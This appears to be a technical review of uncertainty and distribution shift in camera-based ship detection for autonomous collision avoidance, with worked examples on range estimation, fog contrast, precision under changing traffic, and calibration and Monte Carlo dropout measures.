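# Uncertainty and distribution shift in neural perception for autonomous ship collision avoidance

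## What does the detector do on an autonomous ship?

An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its navigation without a person at the controls. To avoid collisions, it needs to know what vessels, buoys and people are around it. The detector is a neural network that provides part of this information by finding objects in camera images and other sensor data. For each object, it outputs a box marking the object's position in the image, a class such as "cargo ship" or "buoy", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A larger situational awareness system combines these detections with data from radar and other sensors and tracks each object over time. The collision avoidance system uses the combined information to judge the risk of collision and choose a manoeuvre.

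A detector learns from images that people have labelled, and it may do well on those images but poorly in another sea or season, or with another lens. Its errors also grow in the later steps that decide how to steer. A bounding box a few pixels too low can make another ship seem hundreds of metres closer than it is, and a boat the detector misses may never enter the collision-avoidance calculation.

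### From image to rudder

*NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shipboard system that covers most of the chain and tests it on recordings from a voyage among the islands off Zhoushan, China. A camera mounted 12.5 m high films the water ahead, and once a second the system runs a small detector on one frame. The ship's radar measures the range and bearing of whatever returns an echo, and a receiver picks up signals from the automatic identification system (AIS), the radio transponders that larger ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed.

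The software next works out which of these observations come from the same object. It pairs AIS reports with radar echoes by comparing position, speed and course, and averages each pair, giving radar less weight at long range because its position error grows with distance. It then matches each camera box to one of the averaged positions, using the bearing and how low the box sits in the image. The result is a track, a running estimate of one object's position and velocity. NavEYE uses the tracks to calculate how close each ship will come and how soon, and marks the dangerous ones in orange on a screen.

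NavEYE stops there, and a person decides what to do. In autonomous collision avoidance, software also chooses a new course or speed and sends it to the autopilot, which moves the rudder. The turn changes the camera's view, and the cycle repeats.

Matching camera boxes to ships is itself a source of error. In the NavEYE tests, Liu and colleagues paired boxes with the right ship 97% of the time in open water, but only 75% of the time in narrow channels, where several ships often lie on nearly the same bearing. An accurate box can therefore be given another ship's speed and course. Losing a sensor can also make a ship's estimated position jump. In a simulated loss of AIS, switching straight to radar moved a ferry's estimated position by 210 m. Blending the old track into the new one reduced the jump to 23 m.

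The clearest commercial use in 2026 is also advice to a crew. The shipowner Seaspan has taken a watchkeeping aid made by Orca AI from limited trials to 100 ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*. Torsten Pedersen, who ran that rollout, reports immediate safety improvements, but he speaks as a customer and gives no figures. Orca AI's chief executive says that a human will always stay in the loop. Two other companies, SEA.AI and Anschütz, agreed in August to add camera and thermal detection to a navigation suite for ships' bridges. MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) reports that design and validation work was only then beginning. The companies themselves describe the suite as fit for autonomous navigation under the new MASS Code, the international code for autonomous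 ships. The Maritime Executive's *Texas A&M Researchers Develop "Smart" Collision-Avoidance System* (2026) describes Smart-Sea, a research prototype at Texas A&M University that classifies objects in radar images and recommends manoeuvres to the crew. By contrast, Han and colleagues reported field tests of autonomous control in 2020 on an unmanned research craft, ARAGON, but such a trial is far from routine service on a merchant ship.

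### What each sensor misses

No sensor on a ship covers everything. The table condenses a comparison from *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, a survey of shipboard sensing by Liu, Song and colleagues (2026).

| Sensor | What it provides | Range | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Detailed colour image | Medium | Darkness, haze, rain, snow, glare |
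| Thermal camera | Image of emitted heat | Medium | Hot backgrounds, heavy rain |
| AIS | Identity, position, course and speed, as broadcast | Long | Transponders switched off, false signals, radio interference |
| S-band radar | Range to 10–30 m, bearing to 1–2.3° | Long | Echoes from waves, rain, other radars |
| X-band radar | Range to 1–15 m, bearing to 0.5–1° | Long | Echoes from waves, rain, snow, other radars |
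| Lidar (laser ranging) | Precise three-dimensional points | Short to medium | Rain, snow, haze, strong light, reflections off the water |

Many vessels do not carry AIS. International Maritime Organization (IMO) rules, summarised in IMO's *AIS transponders*, require it on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards on other voyages, and all passenger ships. Small commercial vessels and cruising yachts do not have to carry it, according to *Automatic identification system (AIS)* from Britain's Royal Yachting Association. National authorities decide how far the requirement applies to fishing vessels and ships below 150 gross tonnage, according to the British guidance note *MGN 610* (2020).

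Radar can detect a vessel without its cooperation, but only if the vessel's echo stands out from the waves. A wooden or plastic boat lying low in the water may not produce a strong enough echo, which is why cameras matter for small craft. A yacht with a weak echo and no AIS may appear only in the camera image, leaving no second sensor to correct the detector if it fails. SEA.AI and Anschütz make the same argument for their product and have a commercial interest in it, but the collision regulations also warn navigators that radar may not pick up small vessels, ice and floating objects at an adequate range.

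### The duties that depend on perception

Those regulations are the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs). NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026) reproduces their text. Several of the rules assume that a person or machine has already seen the other vessel.

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means, to fully appraise the situation. Rule 7 requires a vessel to use all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists, and "if there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist." It also forbids assumptions based on scanty information and includes the navigator's classic test, that there is a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change.

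Under Rule 8, action to avoid a collision must be positive and taken in ample time. A change of course or speed should be large enough for another vessel to notice readily, by eye or by radar, and a series of small alterations is bad practice. So a collision avoidance system cannot respond to a doubtful detection by changing course a degree or two and waiting for the next frame.

Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Rule 17 requires the other vessel to hold its course and speed. It may act alone only once it becomes apparent that the first is not giving way as required. If the give-way vessel fails to detect the other, both vessels therefore lose time to avoid a collision.

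The detector's class label matters as well as its bounding box. Rule 18 requires a power-driven vessel to keep clear of sailing vessels and vessels engaged in fishing, whichever side they are on. If a trawler with her nets out approaches from port and the detector labels her a cargo ship, own ship would hold course under Rule 15 when Rule 18 requires it to give way. These duties apply only while the vessels are in sight of one another, which the COLREGs define as one being visible from the other by eye. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead and sets different duties.

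### Closest approach

To turn a track into a judgement of risk, software usually calculates two quantities: the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time until the ships reach it (TCPA). Let r be the target's position relative to own ship and v its velocity relative to own ship. If both ships hold course and speed, the relative position after t seconds is r + v·t. The length of that vector is smallest when

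TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

and the distance at that moment is

DCPA = |r + v·TCPA|

Here r·v is the dot product of the two vectors. A negative TCPA means that the ships have already passed their closest point.

For example, a target 2,000 m east and 2,000 m north of own ship steers west at 5 m/s while own ship steers north at 5 m/s. With east first and north second, the relative position is r = (2,000, 2,000) and the relative velocity is v = (−5, 0) − (0, 5) = (−5, −5). Their dot product is −20,000 and |v|² is 50, so TCPA is 400 s. By then the relative position is (0, 0), so DCPA is zero and the ships will collide in under seven minutes unless one of them manoeuvres. The target lies to starboard, so own ship must give way.

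Now suppose the system has placed the target 300 m too far north, perhaps by matching its box to the wrong radar echo. With r = (2,000, 2,300) and the same velocity, TCPA becomes 430 s and DCPA becomes 212 m. A system set to act only when DCPA is below 200 m would hold its course and collide with the target.

The same numbers show why Rule 8 requires action in ample time. If own ship turns 30° to starboard at once and keeps her speed, she passes about 730 m astern of the target. If she makes the same turn 300 s later, with 100 s left to run, the distance is about 180 m. Both figures ignore the time a ship takes to answer her rudder, so in practice the late turn would leave even less distance. A detector that finds the target late can therefore remove most of the available passing distance.

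### Range from a single camera

The calculation needs a position, and a camera image on its own contains only directions. To get a range from it, software can use the height of the camera and the assumption that the sea is flat. Let h be the camera's height, f its focal length in pixels, and Δ the number of pixels between the horizon and the target's waterline, which is the bottom edge of the box. The waterline lies below the horizontal by an angle whose tangent is h/d, where d is the range. In the image the same tangent is Δ/f. Hence

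d ≈ h·f/Δ

With a camera 10 m above the water, a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a waterline 10 pixels below the horizon, the range is 2,000 m. If the bottom of the box is one pixel too low, the estimated range is about 1,820 m; if it is one pixel too high, the estimate is about 2,220 m. These numbers are close to those of real equipment such as NavEYE, whose camera is mounted higher but has a shorter focal length, about 1,570 pixels based on its stated field of view. Its product h·f is within 2% of the example's.

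The range error grows quickly with distance. At 500 m, a one-pixel error changes the estimated range by about 12 m. At 4,000 m, the waterline is only 5 pixels below the horizon, and a one-pixel error gives an estimate of 3,330 or 5,000 m. The survey *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) gives the general rule for road cameras that, even with perfect calibration, the range error grows with the square of the distance, whether the system uses one camera or two.

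The horizon can also cause errors in the distance estimate. Because the Earth is round, the visible horizon is at a finite distance, about 3.57 km times the square root of the camera's height in metres. *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation* (2018) uses this formula to set up its horizon. For a camera at 10 m, the visible horizon is 11.3 km away and appears about 3.5 pixels below the true horizontal. The formula for the ship's distance needs Δ measured from the true horizontal, so software that measures it from the visible horizon would place the ship in the example at roughly 3,000 m rather than 2,000 m.

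Finding the true horizontal requires knowing the camera's tilt, which changes as the ship pitches and rolls. In the example, one pixel corresponds to 0.03° of tilt, so an error of 0.1° puts the target at about 1,480 or 3,070 m. Kiefer, Quan and Zell (2025), in *Approximate Supervised Object Distance Estimation on Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, reject the geometric method for this reason and train the detector to output a distance with each box. They tested this on images from small boats off the east coast of the United States. One of their networks was wrong by an average of 18 m for boats within 100 m. Between 400 and 500 m, its average error was 75 m for boats and 129 m for buoys. The geometric method did worse in their comparison, with 40% outliers against 12% for the trained detector. An older survey, *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (2016),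 recommends such range estimates only for rough distinctions, such as near or far, approaching or receding.

A camera measures bearing much more accurately than range. In the example, an error of one pixel sideways is 0.03°, which at 2,000 m shifts the target by just 1 m, against 200 m for a pixel up or down. A camera with a good compass is therefore well suited to the constant-bearing test of Rule 7. On an exact collision course, a pure range error leaves DCPA at zero but makes the estimated time to collision wrong. The ships in the worked case close by about 70 m in ten seconds, so at 2,000 m a one-pixel flicker can make two frames taken ten seconds apart show the target moving away. For this reason, trackers smooth over many frames, and systems such as NavEYE take their ranges from radar and AIS whenever they can, which again leaves the small boat that appears on neither as the hard case.

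### Misses, false alarms and uncertainty

A detector can fail to find an object that is there, which is a miss, or report one that is not, which is a false alarm. Two ratios summarise how often this happens on a set of labelled images:

Recall = objects found / (objects found + objects missed)

Precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false alarms)

The system discards detections whose confidence falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more real objects, but also more reflections and wave crests. Missing an object can lead to a collision. A false alarm is usually less serious, but Rule 8 calls for bold alterations, so a ship avoiding a patch of glare may make a large turn towards another vessel.

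Kiefer, who works for the marine vision company LOOKOUT, and colleagues report recall between 0.68 and 0.74 for four detectors, with precision between 0.82 and 0.87. Even the best of the four missed about a quarter of the labelled objects. These figures are for single images, and a ship has many chances to detect the same target. But successive frames are not independent, because the conditions that hide a grey dinghy in one frame, such as low sun or its small size, are usually still there a second later. A detector with a recall of 0.74 is therefore more likely to miss a boat five times running than the 1 in 840 chance it would have if the frames were independent.

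Published scores also depend on what counts as correct, and a detector can score well while giving poor distance estimates. A common convention accepts a box if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box 20 pixels high that sits 5 pixels too low passes with a ratio of 0.6, but the flat-sea formula would then put the ship in the example at 1,330 m instead of 2,000 m. A box 5 pixels too high would also pass, and would put the ship at 4,000 m.

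Two kinds of uncertainty underlie these errors. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A speck six pixels wide in haze might be a yacht or a buoy, and more training would not settle which, though a closer look or another sensor might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned. The detector may fail on an unusual workboat that is close, well lit and easy for a person to recognise, because its training images included nothing similar. Training on images of similar boats would help. The distinction matters to a ship because slowing down for a better view is a sensible response to haze but does little to help the detector recognise the workboat.

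Epistemic uncertainty becomes a practical problem under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a network and the data it processes in use. In the NavEYE tests, Liu and colleagues first ran a detector trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, on their images from Zhoushan. Its mean average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, was 58%. After further training on a large set of ship images, the same network scored 91% on the same test. The architecture had not changed, so the improvement came from a closer match between training and use. Their best version, which works on larger images, reached 94%, but the test recordings contain no fog, rain or strong backlight, so that figure applies only to fair weather.

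The shift from holiday photographs to a Chinese shipping channel is abrupt, and a developer who tests the network in the channel will notice it. A gradual shift, such as salt building up on a lens over days, is harder to notice because no single image looks unusual.

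## How do conditions at sea change what the detector sees?

Moving from everyday photographs to the Zhoushan channel simultaneously changed the light, the camera, the size of the ships in the image and the objects the detector had to find. These changes harm a detector in different ways and need different remedies, so it helps to separate them.

Fog, glare, darkness, salt on the lens or an ageing camera can change how a familiar ship looks in an image. The mix of objects can also change, as when a ship leaves a harbour full of tugs, ferries and buoys for hours of nearly empty sea. Finally, the relationship between a ship's appearance and its correct label can change. Large sails used to be a reliable sign of a sailing vessel, which power-driven ships must keep clear of. Some new cargo ships carry rigid sails to save fuel while running their engines, and the COLREGs count a vessel under sail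 as a sailing vessel only if she is not using her engine. A detector that learned to associate sails with the class "sailing vessel" would mislabel such a ship even in a clear image.

If x is the image and y is the correct label, fog changes p(x | y), how a given kind of object looks. Leaving harbour changes p(y), how common each kind is, even if every ship looks the same. A cargo ship with sails changes the rule that connects appearance to label, so the same appearance now has a different correct label.

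Labels differ between datasets even when no new vessel types appear. The Singapore Maritime Dataset has ten classes and SeaShips has six. In *WUTDet*, Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) labelled all 381,378 vessels in their dataset "ship". They reasonably argue that distant ships are too small to classify reliably. They also argue that the type of ship matters little for avoiding collisions, which is hard to reconcile with Rule 18, under which some types of vessel must keep clear of others. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) describes tests, not at sea, that separate the effect of mismatched labels from that of changes in appearance. Detectors lost the most performance when moved from varied, general datasets to narrow settings, and these losses remained after allowing for mismatched labels.

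### Sudden and gradual shift

A shift can happen between one frame and the next or build up over years. The table lists common causes in order of how long they take.

| Time | Images | Mix of objects | Meaning of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Low sun entering the frame, spray, a replacement camera | | A software update with a new list of classes |
| Minutes to hours | Dusk, thickening fog | Leaving harbour for open water | |
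| Days to months | Salt and soot on the lens, lower winter sun, ice | Summer yachts, fishing seasons | |
| Years | Sensor noise, scratches on the camera housing | More wind-farm service craft | Cargo ships with sails |

Gradual causes can also overlap. A lens may get dirty while the days grow shorter, and the two effects add up.

### How fog removes a ship from the image

Fog weakens the light coming from a ship and adds light of its own, which the air scatters into the camera. The survey of restricted visibility by Liu and colleagues gives the standard model for each pixel, known as Koschmieder's law:

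image = scene × t + haze × (1 − t)

Here "scene" is the brightness without fog, "haze" is the brightness of the fog itself, and t is the share of the ship's light that reaches the camera. In uniform fog,

t = exp(−β·d)

where d is the range and β, the extinction coefficient, sets how quickly the fog removes light. Subtracting the haze from both sides of the first equation gives

image − haze = (scene − haze) × t

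so the contrast between the ship and the fog behind her shrinks by the factor t.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026) define visibility as the range at which contrast falls to 2%, roughly the lowest the human eye can detect. Since ln(0.02) is −3.912, β is 3.912 divided by the visibility.

In 4 km visibility, β is 0.00098 per metre, and a ship 2 km away keeps exp(−1.96), or 14%, of its contrast. If its dark hull differs from the sky by 150 of the image's 255 grey levels in clear air, the difference falls to 21 levels in this haze. In 2 km visibility, the difference is only 3 levels, which camera noise can hide. Yet the traffic restrictions that Feng and colleagues list allow normal navigation at visibilities between 2 and 4 km, so a ship may be at full speed when its camera has lost most of the contrast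 of ships 2 km away.

The change can be very slow from frame to frame. If visibility falls from 10 km to 4 km over an hour, the ship's contrast at 2 km falls from 46% to 14%. At one frame per second, the average drop is less than 0.01 percentage points per frame.

In the earlier crossing example, the target starts about 2,830 m away. At that range, 4 km visibility leaves 6% of its contrast. If the detector needs 14%, it doesn't detect the target until the range falls to 2,000 m, nearly two minutes later. The same 30° turn then gives a passing distance of about 520 m instead of 730 m.

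Salt on the lens fits a similar formula, except that t depends on position in the image instead of range. A patch of salt therefore obscures ships at any distance, including nearby ones that fog would leave visible. A vessel on a collision course keeps a steady bearing, so while own ship holds its heading, the same patch can cover the other vessel throughout its approach.

### Measured losses in fog, and what dehazing recovers

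Feng and colleagues trained YOLO11, a widely used detector, on the Singapore Maritime Dataset and measured how fog affected it. They rendered the same simulated scenes at eleven visibilities, changing only the haze, and repeated the test after running the images through each of six dehazing programs. The table gives mean average precision for the original images and for those processed by either AOD-Net, an early program, or IPC, the best of the six at most visibilities. A box counts as correct if it meets the usual overlap threshold of one half.

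| Visibility | No dehazing | AOD-Net | IPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 69.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| 2,000 m | 58.7% | 60.5% | 68.1% |
| 1,000 m | 46.6% | 47.5% | 62.2% |
| 800 m | 42.4% | 44.4% | 58.8% |
| 500 m | 15.6% | 27.5% | 45.1% |
| 300 m | 7.8% | 15.4% | 31.4% |

The score falls faster as the fog thickens, losing 23 points as visibility drops from 4,000 to 1,000 m and another 27 from 800 to 500 m. A detector that has worked for an hour in slowly thickening fog may therefore fail within a few minutes.

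Measured against the score at 4,000 m, IPC recovered about 60% of the loss at 800 m but less than 40% at 300 m. The fog equation helps explain this limit. To recover the original scene, a program has to divide the remaining contrast by t, which also multiplies the camera noise by 7 when t is 14% and by 50 when t is 2%. A learned program can fill in some of the missing detail, but that detail comes from other ships in its training images.

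Feng and colleagues convert these gains into distances. With IPC, the detector scores as well at 800 m visibility as it would without it at 2,009 m, and they suggest that traffic authorities could therefore relax restrictions. Their evidence does not support this. The 2,009 m figure is an average over simulated images with perfectly even haze, and on real foggy images they compared only two of the programs, by eye and without labels. Dehazing on one ship also does not help the crews of other ships.

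### A change of traffic

A change in traffic can make a detector's reports less trustworthy even when every ship looks exactly as it did in training. Before it reports anything, a detector considers many candidate regions of the image, most of them water, sky or shore. Let r be its recall, a the share of false candidates that it wrongly reports as objects, and π the share of candidates that are real. Then

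precision = r·π / (r·π + a·(1 − π))

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and assesses 1,000 candidates. In a harbour where 100 of the candidates are real objects, it finds 90 of them and raises 9 false alarms, so its precision (the share of its reports that are correct) is 91%. In open water where only 10 are real, it finds 9 and raises about 10 false alarms, so its precision falls to 48% even though its recall and false-alarm rate are the same.

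A recall of 0.9 is optimistic. Kiefer and colleagues measured 0.74 for their best detector, which would lower the two precisions to 89% and 43%. The detector in the example would need a false-alarm rate of 0.09% to get back to 91% precision in open water. Raising the confidence threshold far enough to achieve that could make it miss some of the few vessels present.

*Why Domain Matters* (Wille, Miller and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this effect in underwater images. The researchers trained a detector on images of sea urchins, starfish and other seabed animals, then scored it separately on different kinds of scene. Precision was 85% in crowded images and 76% in sparse ones. Recall also fell, from 81% to 74%, so the sparse images must also have been harder in some other way. Recall was 88% in clear water and 76% in poor visibility. It was lowest, at 67%, in images with a plain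 background, compared with 84% for a complex background, although one might expect a plain background to help.

Ship datasets can hide false alarms. Liang and colleagues removed every image without a ship from WUTDet, and the remaining images contain 3.8 ships on average. Testing on WUTDet therefore cannot show how often a detector raises false alarms over an empty sea, which is what a camera sees for much of an ocean passage.

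### Weather, light and a change of waters

WUTDet is the largest of the ship datasets that Liang and colleagues compare, with 100,576 images from the waters off Zhoushan. A camera on one 35 m port supply vessel recorded most of them over three months. Liang and colleagues trained 20 detectors on the dataset and scored them separately in fog, glare, low light, rain and normal conditions. Their score is an average over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. It is stricter than the score used in the fog simulation, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

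Rain had the clearest effect. Every detector scored 5 to 9 points lower than in normal conditions, and the best one, DEIM-D-FINE-S, fell from 71.9% to 65.5%. It scored 70.7% in glare and 72.9% in both fog and low light, where it did slightly better than in normal conditions. The paper's results show every model scoring higher in fog, although its text describes fog as degrading them all.

The score on foggy images may understate the harm fog does, because annotators can label only the ships they can see, and fog hides the distant ones, which are the hardest to detect. The foggy images have 2.9 labelled ships each, against 4.0 in normal conditions. A ship that neither the annotator nor the detector can see does not count as a miss. The simulated scenes avoid this problem because the ships stay in place as the haze thickens. There are only 578 low-light images, but they have as many labelled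 ships each as the normal ones, so their good score needs another explanation.

The detectors had also trained on similar weather from the same waters. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without such training, using simulated drone images of a city. A detector trained only in clear weather had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.62 on new clear images. On the hardest of three test sets with mixed weather, these fell to 0.16 and 0.14. Detectors trained on a single weather effect did better on that set, with precision of 0.40 to 0.46 and recall of about 0.25. The choice of effect made little difference, and a detector trained on images with falling maple leaves did as well as one trained on images with rain.

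Detection scores fell more when the waters and camera changed than when the weather changed. Liang and colleagues built a second test set, Ship-GEN, from parts of WUTDet and two other datasets, WSODD and WaterScenes. DEIM-D-FINE-S, trained on WUTDet, scored 71.8% on WUTDet's own test images and 46.3% on Ship-GEN. The same model scored 31.9% on Ship-GEN when trained on WSODD and 25.4% when trained on WaterScenes. Scores might be even lower on wholly new waters, because Ship-GEN contains some images from each training source.

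Much of the difference in scores between the training sets comes from small objects. On objects below 32 × 32 pixels, the detector trained on WUTDet scored 44.6% and the one trained on WSODD scored 5.4%. On large ships, the WSODD detector was slightly ahead. For the camera in the range example, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 10 m boat at 2 km is 10 pixels long. The small class makes up 35% of the labelled ships in WUTDet, but only 0.16% in the public part of SeaShips, which was filmed by port surveillance cameras. A detector trained on SeaShips would have almost no examples of the small objects that a ship needs to detect early.

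### Generated and simulated training data

Real images of bad weather are scarce, so developers synthesize them. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes simple methods that complement the fog equation. Multiplying an image by an illumination factor below 1 turns day into dusk, adding a layer of bright streaks produces rain, and covering part of the image with a mask produces snow. Applying the darkening, rain and fog steps in sequence produces a rainy, foggy night.

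Song, Huo and colleagues (2025) instead used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make whole images. Their generated set, AIMO, has 66,626 pictures of 15 kinds of maritime object in sun, cloud, fog, rainstorm, and sunset or night. They also collected RMO, a set of 32,418 real images of the same kinds of object, in which bad weather and some objects, such as buoys and inflatable boats, are rare. They aimed to classify the real images without using any of their labels, a technique called unsupervised domain adaptation.

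The classifier learns from the labelled generated images. Meanwhile, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones using the classifier's internal features, and the training adjusts the classifier to make this harder. This favours features that generated and real ships share. On its own, the method classified 61.6% of the real images correctly. Randomly disturbing the features during training raised accuracy to 69.4%. Guidance from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, brought it to 71.3%, and starting with the easier generated images brought it to 73.7%.

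In fog, the full method was more than 18 points better than a program that sorted the unlabelled real images into groups. That is a weak baseline, and without a comparison to a classifier trained on real labels, it is unclear how much of the loss the method recovered. The classifier also trained on the same real images it was tested on, though without their labels, and a ship entering unfamiliar weather would not have those images in advance. Song and colleagues used pictures of single objects, many of them cropped from larger scenes, so their results do not cover boats that a detector fails to find.

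Simulation has produced a larger gain for lidar. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) describes a simulator for groups of unmanned vessels and a test on SeePerSea, a set of real lidar recordings. A detector trained only on the real recordings scored 55.1% in average precision. Training it on simulated data first raised this to 76.6%, and after the same pretraining, a fifth of the real data was enough to reach 57.3%. The comparison detector started from random weights, so some of the gain may come from extra training on lidar data of any kind. The test covered only distances up to 100 m from the vessel, which are more relevant to docking than to avoiding a ship 2 km away.

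A simulator can produce any weather, but it can include only vessels that someone has modelled. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) presents a simulator for ports and inland waterways that comes with two vessel models, a large container ship and a fishing boat. Users have to import any others. Training on those two alone would make up for the lack of foggy images but leave the training data with too few types of ship.

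Infrared cameras and radar do not depend on visible light. Liu and colleagues rate thermal cameras as usable in almost all weather and attribute S-band radar's robustness in haze, rain and snow to its long wavelength. None of the experiments described here measured how many of the ships that a visible-light detector misses either sensor would detect. WUTDet could have allowed a first comparison with thermal imaging, because the camera unit on the supply vessel included a thermal imager, but Liang and colleagues used only the visible-light video.

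### Slow drift on a single ship

None of these studies follows one detector on one ship as conditions slowly change. They compare separate sets of images, setting clear against foggy, one region against another, and generated against real. Feng and colleagues come closest for fog, with eleven levels of visibility, but each level is a separate set of simulated images rather than part of a continuous voyage.

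WUTDet has some of the data needed, with three months of video mostly from one vessel. But Liang and colleagues grouped their results by weather, not by date, and discarded severely blurred frames, which could include those shot through a lens caked in salt. Three months is also too short to show all four seasons or how a camera ages.

A study of slow drift would need to keep the bad frames, leave the detector unchanged and score it every week for a year or more. AIS reports from passing ships could provide much of the reference data, because they would show which vessels were in view when the detector detected nothing. For boats without AIS, people would still have to label some images by hand.

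## Can the detector say how unsure it is?

AIS reports and hand-made labels can show how well a detector performed on past images. Collision avoidance also depends on judging how far to trust current detections, which have no labels. An uncertainty estimate needs no labels on board because software calculates it from the network's response to the current image. The simplest candidate is the confidence score that comes with every bounding box.

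### Why a confidence score is not a probability of being right

For each object, the last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive scores that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network has three classes, "cargo ship", "sailing vessel" and "buoy", and outputs the logits 4, 1 and 0. The softmax scores are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. These sum to 100%, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't ensure that predictions scored at 93.6% are right 93.6% of the time.

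The scores have to add up to 1 over the three classes, so the network must divide the whole score for a floating oil drum among them, with nothing left for "none of these". The formula also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 6 to each gives 10, 7 and 6 but leaves the scores unchanged. Training makes matters worse because the loss keeps falling as the score of the correct class approaches 1, so the network goes on enlarging its logits for images it already classifies correctly. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, cite earlier work which found that the resulting mismatch between confidence and accuracy is usually towards overconfidence.

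Many detectors, including recent YOLO versions, calculate a separate score between 0 and 1 for each class, so an oil drum can score low on all of them. But these scores come from the same kind of training, and they don't measure how often the detector is right either.

Calibration is the agreement between a detector's confidence scores and how often its detections are correct. Among all detections with a score near 0.8, about 80% should be correct. To check this, a developer groups labelled detections by score and compares each group's average score with the share that is correct. If 150 of 200 detections scored around 0.9 are correct, the detector is overconfident by about 15 percentage points in that group.

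A detector's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be of little use. If 85% of its detections are correct and it scores every one 0.85, its calibration is perfect, but the scores don't separate correct detections from wrong ones.

Calibration also depends on the traffic, for the same reason that precision fell between harbour and open water in the earlier example. Suppose detections with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time in the harbour, or odds of 9 to 1. In open water, the odds that any candidate is real start 11 times lower (1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9), so detections with the same score have odds of 9 to 11 and are right only 45% of the time.

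### Temperature scaling

The usual fix for overconfidence is to divide every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. A developer chooses T using labelled images that the network did not train on, picking the value that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the score for the correct class. The network itself stays unchanged. With T = 2, the logits in the example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top score drops from 93.6% to 73.6%.

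Temperature scaling never changes a label, because the largest logit stays the largest. It also applies the same T to every image. A temperature chosen in clear weather corrects the average overconfidence in clear weather. It will be too low in fog if fog makes the network wrong more often without lowering its scores.

Correcting a detector's confidence scores does not make its detections more accurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes a test by Kuzucu and colleagues on street scenes with simulated fog. Isotonic regression, a more flexible kind of rescaling, cut the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately in the fog. A collision avoidance system could use the corrected scores to judge how much to rely on each detection, but the detected positions would be no more accurate.

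### Disagreement between networks

A single network gives one answer per image, but a developer can train several on the same data and compare their answers. The answers tend to match on images like those in the training set and can differ on other images, where the data did little to constrain the networks. The size of the difference is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout gets this effect from a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network several times, with different neurons switched off each time. Becktor and colleagues used ten passes with a 10% chance of dropping each neuron.

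Two quantities summarise the results. The entropy of a set of scores measures how evenly they spread over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average scores p̄ over all the passes. Mutual information subtracts from it the average entropy of the individual passes:

mutual information = H(p̄) − average of H(p_t)

The table shows three cases, each with two classes, "ship" and "buoy", and two passes. Entropies are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms.

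| "Ship" score, pass 1 | "Ship" score, pass 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |

When the passes give 0.99 and 0.01, each output is nearly certain, but the two conflict. Ideally, this happens for the unusual workboat that no training image resembled. When both passes give 0.5, they agree, and their outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous, as it would be for the speck in haze. Predictive entropy is the same in both cases, but mutual information is high in the first and low in the second. Most authors therefore treat mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Becktor and colleagues list it under aleatoric uncertainty and write that similar samples give a high value, but their own formula gives a low value for similar samples.

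When both passes give 0.99, both measures are close to zero, even if the object is actually a buoy. The passes share most of their neurons and all of their training data, so they can easily make the same mistake.

Dropout can also measure the uncertainty in a bounding box. *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) describes a system for radar images that runs the box-predicting part of the network several times and measures how much the resulting boxes overlap. The system then ranks the images so that people can deal with the doubtful ones. For a ship's camera, the spread of the box's bottom edge matters most, because the range estimate depends on where that edge is. Even a spread of zero doesn't guarantee a correct range, because every pass could put the edge two pixels too low.

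An ensemble averages the outputs of separate networks, each trained from a different random start or on a different selection of the data. The formulas for entropy and mutual information stay the same. According to *Uncertainties in Iceberg Detection from Satellite Data* (Kuhn, Schweizer and Brockt-Haßauer, 2025), it is well established that ensembles usually outperform Monte Carlo dropout. However, five networks take five times as long to train and run as one.

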